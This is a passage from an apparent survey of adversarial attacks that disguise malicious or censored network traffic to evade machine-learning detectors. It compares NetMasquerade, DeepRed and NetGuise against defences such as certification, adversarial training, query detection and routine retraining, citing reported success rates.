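Whisper's results in the table depend heavily on the choice of attack. Whisper's own evaluation used random delays with added packets as its standard robustness test. Whisper misses about half the attacks on that test and nearly all of them against NetMasquerade.

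NetMasquerade's advantage comes from its model of ordinary traffic as well as from feedback. Amoeba, which learns from a detector's responses without such a model, averaged between 65% and 96% on the six systems. However, Amoeba alters nearly every packet and needs the receiving machine to reassemble them.

The researchers set each detector's alarm threshold to maximise its F1 score, so the table does not show how the systems compare at a false-positive rate that operators could tolerate. Most of the evidence that the attacks kept their effect comes from two kinds of flooding, whose bandwidth hardly changed. The other attacks were replayed recordings, and getting one past a detector is weaker evidence than completing a live intrusion.

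The only added defence in the tests was the certification method BARS. With BARS applied to Whisper and to the recurrent network, NetMasquerade's success rate stayed high on all eight test datasets. On some it was higher than without BARS, probably because the noise that BARS adds made the detector less accurate. These results are consistent with the certificates, because adding packets moved the features beyond the certified distance.

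The researchers suggest three defences they did not test: adversarial training on altered packets, certificates that limit the number of inserted packets, and randomness in the model's verdicts. PANTS and CertTA are existing examples of the first two. The allowance of ten steps indicates roughly what a certificate would have to cover. If every step added a packet, the flow would exceed the limit of six in the simplified scheme used earlier to explain CertTA.

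Randomness is the least certain of the three. NetMasquerade implicitly assumes that the detector's decision boundary stays still, so a detector that switches between models would make learning harder. The attacker could still look for changes that fool most of the models. In a related test, the researchers corrupted the feedback the attacker receives. When 5% of the responses were wrong, the attack's success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and even at 30% the decline was gradual. A defender who misleads probing attackers, as Ennaji and colleagues propose, would therefore have to do so often.

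Detecting the probes may be more promising. Against NetBeacon, the NetMasquerade attack reached 36% of its eventual success rate after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. The query detection of Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras caught most attacks at their 201st query, when the attack on NetBeacon would have reached only about 36% of its eventual success rate. But it compares flows from one address at a time, and the NetMasquerade attacker could spread the probes across a botnet's many addresses. The NetMasquerade study argues that the attack sends too few probes to set off an alarm in common products, but it did not test a defence that looks for similar flows.

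### An attack prepared without the target

An attacker who gets no verdicts from the target detector has to test evasions elsewhere. In *DeepRed* (2025), Hajizadeh, Golchin and colleagues built a control system for infected machines that takes this approach. They trained a substitute detector, looked for feature changes that fooled it, and then made those changes in real packets while the control channel did its usual work, such as running commands and stealing data. Some attacks changed only one feature, sometimes in only one packet.

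Hajizadeh and colleagues assume an attacker outside the network who knows none of the target's features, data or architecture. Their substitute model therefore used different features, training data and preparation steps from the target detectors. The targets were two recent research systems, FlowTransformer and SSCL-IDS, plus a convolutional network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model. Their attack, DeepRed, reduced the targets' detection rates by up to 20%.

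That is a much smaller effect than NetMasquerade's, though DeepRed checked more directly that the malicious activity survived. The lack of feedback is a likely reason for the difference, but the studies also used different detectors and traffic, so comparing them does not show how much feedback matters. DeepRed indicates what a fairly capable attacker can do to an ordinary detector without seeing its verdicts. Its targets had no special defence, so it is not strictly an adaptive test.

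### Retraining on both sides

In a real conflict, the defender also responds. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) let both sides retrain for four rounds in *NetGuise*. They targeted censorship classifiers rather than intrusion detectors. These classifiers use the first 30 packets of encrypted traffic to recognise the kind of application behind it, so that a censor can block it. The evader tried to make blocked traffic look like one particular permitted application.

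The evader in this study controls both ends of a tunnel and can pad and delay packets in both directions. Malware that reports to the attacker's own server is in a similar position. NetGuise cannot add, remove or reorder packets, and by default it can increase bytes by at most 30% and time by at most 50%.

In each round, Wu and colleagues retrained the evader's model, applied it to the test traffic and measured how often it succeeded. They then gave the censor a correctly labelled sample of the disguised flows, mixed it with an equal amount of original training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. On a dataset of encrypted tunnel traffic, NetGuise's success rate fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and then 43.5%.

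Each round helped the censor less than the one before, cutting the attack's success rate by 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and then 3.3 percentage points. If the reductions kept shrinking at that rate, the success rate would level off at about 39%. Other attacks did worse. Adapted versions of PANTS and Amoeba both fell from about 60% to about 17%, and BAP fell from 18.4% to 5.5% in two rounds. Adversarial training can therefore defeat an attack whose changes have little variety and still often fail against one that can find new changes.

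The censor trained only on the latest round's disguises. Training on the disguises from every round might have left the evader fewer options. Wu and colleagues also warn that a classifier which fits disguised traffic ever more closely may start to raise false alarms and block permitted applications.

The rate of 43.5% is an upper limit for a live attack, because in the retraining test NetGuise had access to all 30 packets before changing the first one. When it had to finalise each change as the packet was sent, it succeeded 33.2% of the time on the tunnel traffic and 5.6% on mobile traffic, even though the classifiers had not been retrained. However, NetGuise had to imitate one chosen application, and an attacker who only needs a benign verdict has an easier task.

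Wu and colleagues then changed what the classifier could observe. The table lists the classifier's F1 score on undisguised traffic and NetGuise's success rate.

| What the classifier reads | F1 score | Evasion success |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| First 30 packets, directions and gaps only | 62.1% | 42.3% |
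| First 30 packets, directions only | 41.5% | 2.74% |

Reading 50 packets instead of 30 helped about as much as four rounds of retraining and did not make the classifier less accurate. This test was not adaptive, though, because NetGuise still disguised only the first 30 packets. An attacker who knew about the longer window could keep padding and delaying packets beyond that point, with more overhead. Intrusion detectors that wait for the complete flow record still have an advantage, since the attacker then has to disguise the whole connection, but they raise the alarm later.

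As with feature selection, the low rate in the last row is nearly guaranteed, because NetGuise cannot change the order in which the two sides send packets. The 2.74% consists of flows that the classifier would have confused with the permitted application anyway. With an F1 score of 41.5%, the classifier is nearly useless, and an attacker who could add packets would change the sequence of directions too. Leaving out packet sizes alone lowered F1 by 35 points, and NetGuise still succeeded 42.3% of the time because it could change the delays.

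### Whether real attackers have this access

elShehaby and Matrawy argue that all such tests give the attacker too much. Their review of studies from 2022 onwards found that most still made generous assumptions, above all about access to the detector's verdicts. An intruder with enough control to read the verdicts could simply try things until something worked, and would have little use for elaborate mathematics. elShehaby and Matrawy also cite earlier work by academic and industry researchers who could not identify a real attacker who computed gradients.

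They accept that three approaches are partly practical, and find a drawback in each:

- Blind changes, such as random padding, need no knowledge at all. They work inconsistently and can even make an attack easier to detect.
- Indirect signs of the detector's behaviour, such as response times, also vary with network load and hardware. Collecting them takes a long time, during which the defender may notice.
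- A substitute detector needs suitable training data. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, the Adv-Bot attack assumed access to half of the target's training data, which an infected machine could hardly collect by listening to its network.

They add that research on unrealistic attacks leads to burdensome defences that operators may not need. The warning is fair because many of the defences in earlier sections raise more false alarms or take far more computing time.

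The argument is strongest for a detector that only watches a copy of the traffic and alerts an analyst. It is weaker for one that blocks traffic, because an attack like NetMasquerade can learn from which traffic is dropped. By choosing between alerting and blocking, a defender therefore has some control over whether an adaptive attacker is plausible.

Some evasion also needs neither feedback nor gradients, as Manocchia's padding and the password guessing by Verkerken and colleagues showed. A defence can therefore still be needed against simple attackers even if sophisticated ones never appear.

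### Routine retraining as a defence

elShehaby and Matrawy also point to the time an attack takes to prepare. Operators retrain many models regularly because traffic changes, and by the time the attacker is ready, the model may no longer be the one they studied. Retraining would then act as a defence without any manipulated examples.

To test this, elShehaby and Matrawy trained three models on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and retrained them after each of two further days of recordings, using a random sample of all the data up to that day. The attacker had full knowledge of the first day's model and edited feature records to fool it. They then used the first day's gradients against the retrained models. The table shows the share of malicious flows that each model caught under projected gradient descent.

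| Model | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Retraining clearly weakened the prepared attack, but not equally for every model. The plain network still missed 10% of malicious flows after one day and 14% after two, compared with almost none before the attack. The support vector machine returned to exactly its original scores. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the recovery to a shift in the models' weights, but this does not explain why one model recovered completely and the other only partially.

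The accuracy figures are more dramatic but partly misleading. The convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4% on the day of the attack and recovered to 93.0% after one round of retraining. Even at its worst, the network caught 92% of malicious flows. But the researchers had also edited the benign test flows, and before retraining the network flagged about 75% of them (calculated from the published scores). Most of the recovery therefore came from fewer false alarms on benign flows that an attacker trying to evade detection would not have altered.

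elShehaby and Matrawy chose a very knowledgeable attacker on purpose, reasoning that if the simplest retraining can weaken such an attack, it should do at least as well against a more limited one. The conclusion doesn't follow for attackers who depend on the model in a different way. Their attacker had complete knowledge on the first day and then never updated it. NetMasquerade needs about 75 hours of preparation on public traffic, which the attacker can do in advance, and then learns to evade a particular detector in about an hour. Against that attacker, a model that retrains once a day stays the same for long enough. In the NetGuise study, the evader updated too and kept more than half of its original success rate through four rounds.

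elShehaby and Matrawy themselves expect retraining to have little effect on blind changes, because such changes never depended on the model's gradients. They also note that an update can occasionally make a model vulnerable to an input it used to resist.

In both retraining experiments, the defender had correct labels. elShehaby and Matrawy used a labelled dataset, and Wu and colleagues told the censor the true source of every disguised flow. On a live network, a flow that has evaded the detector looks benign, and an operator who retrains on recent traffic could train the model to treat it as benign. To benefit as NetGuise's censor did, the operator would first have to find the attacks that the detector missed.
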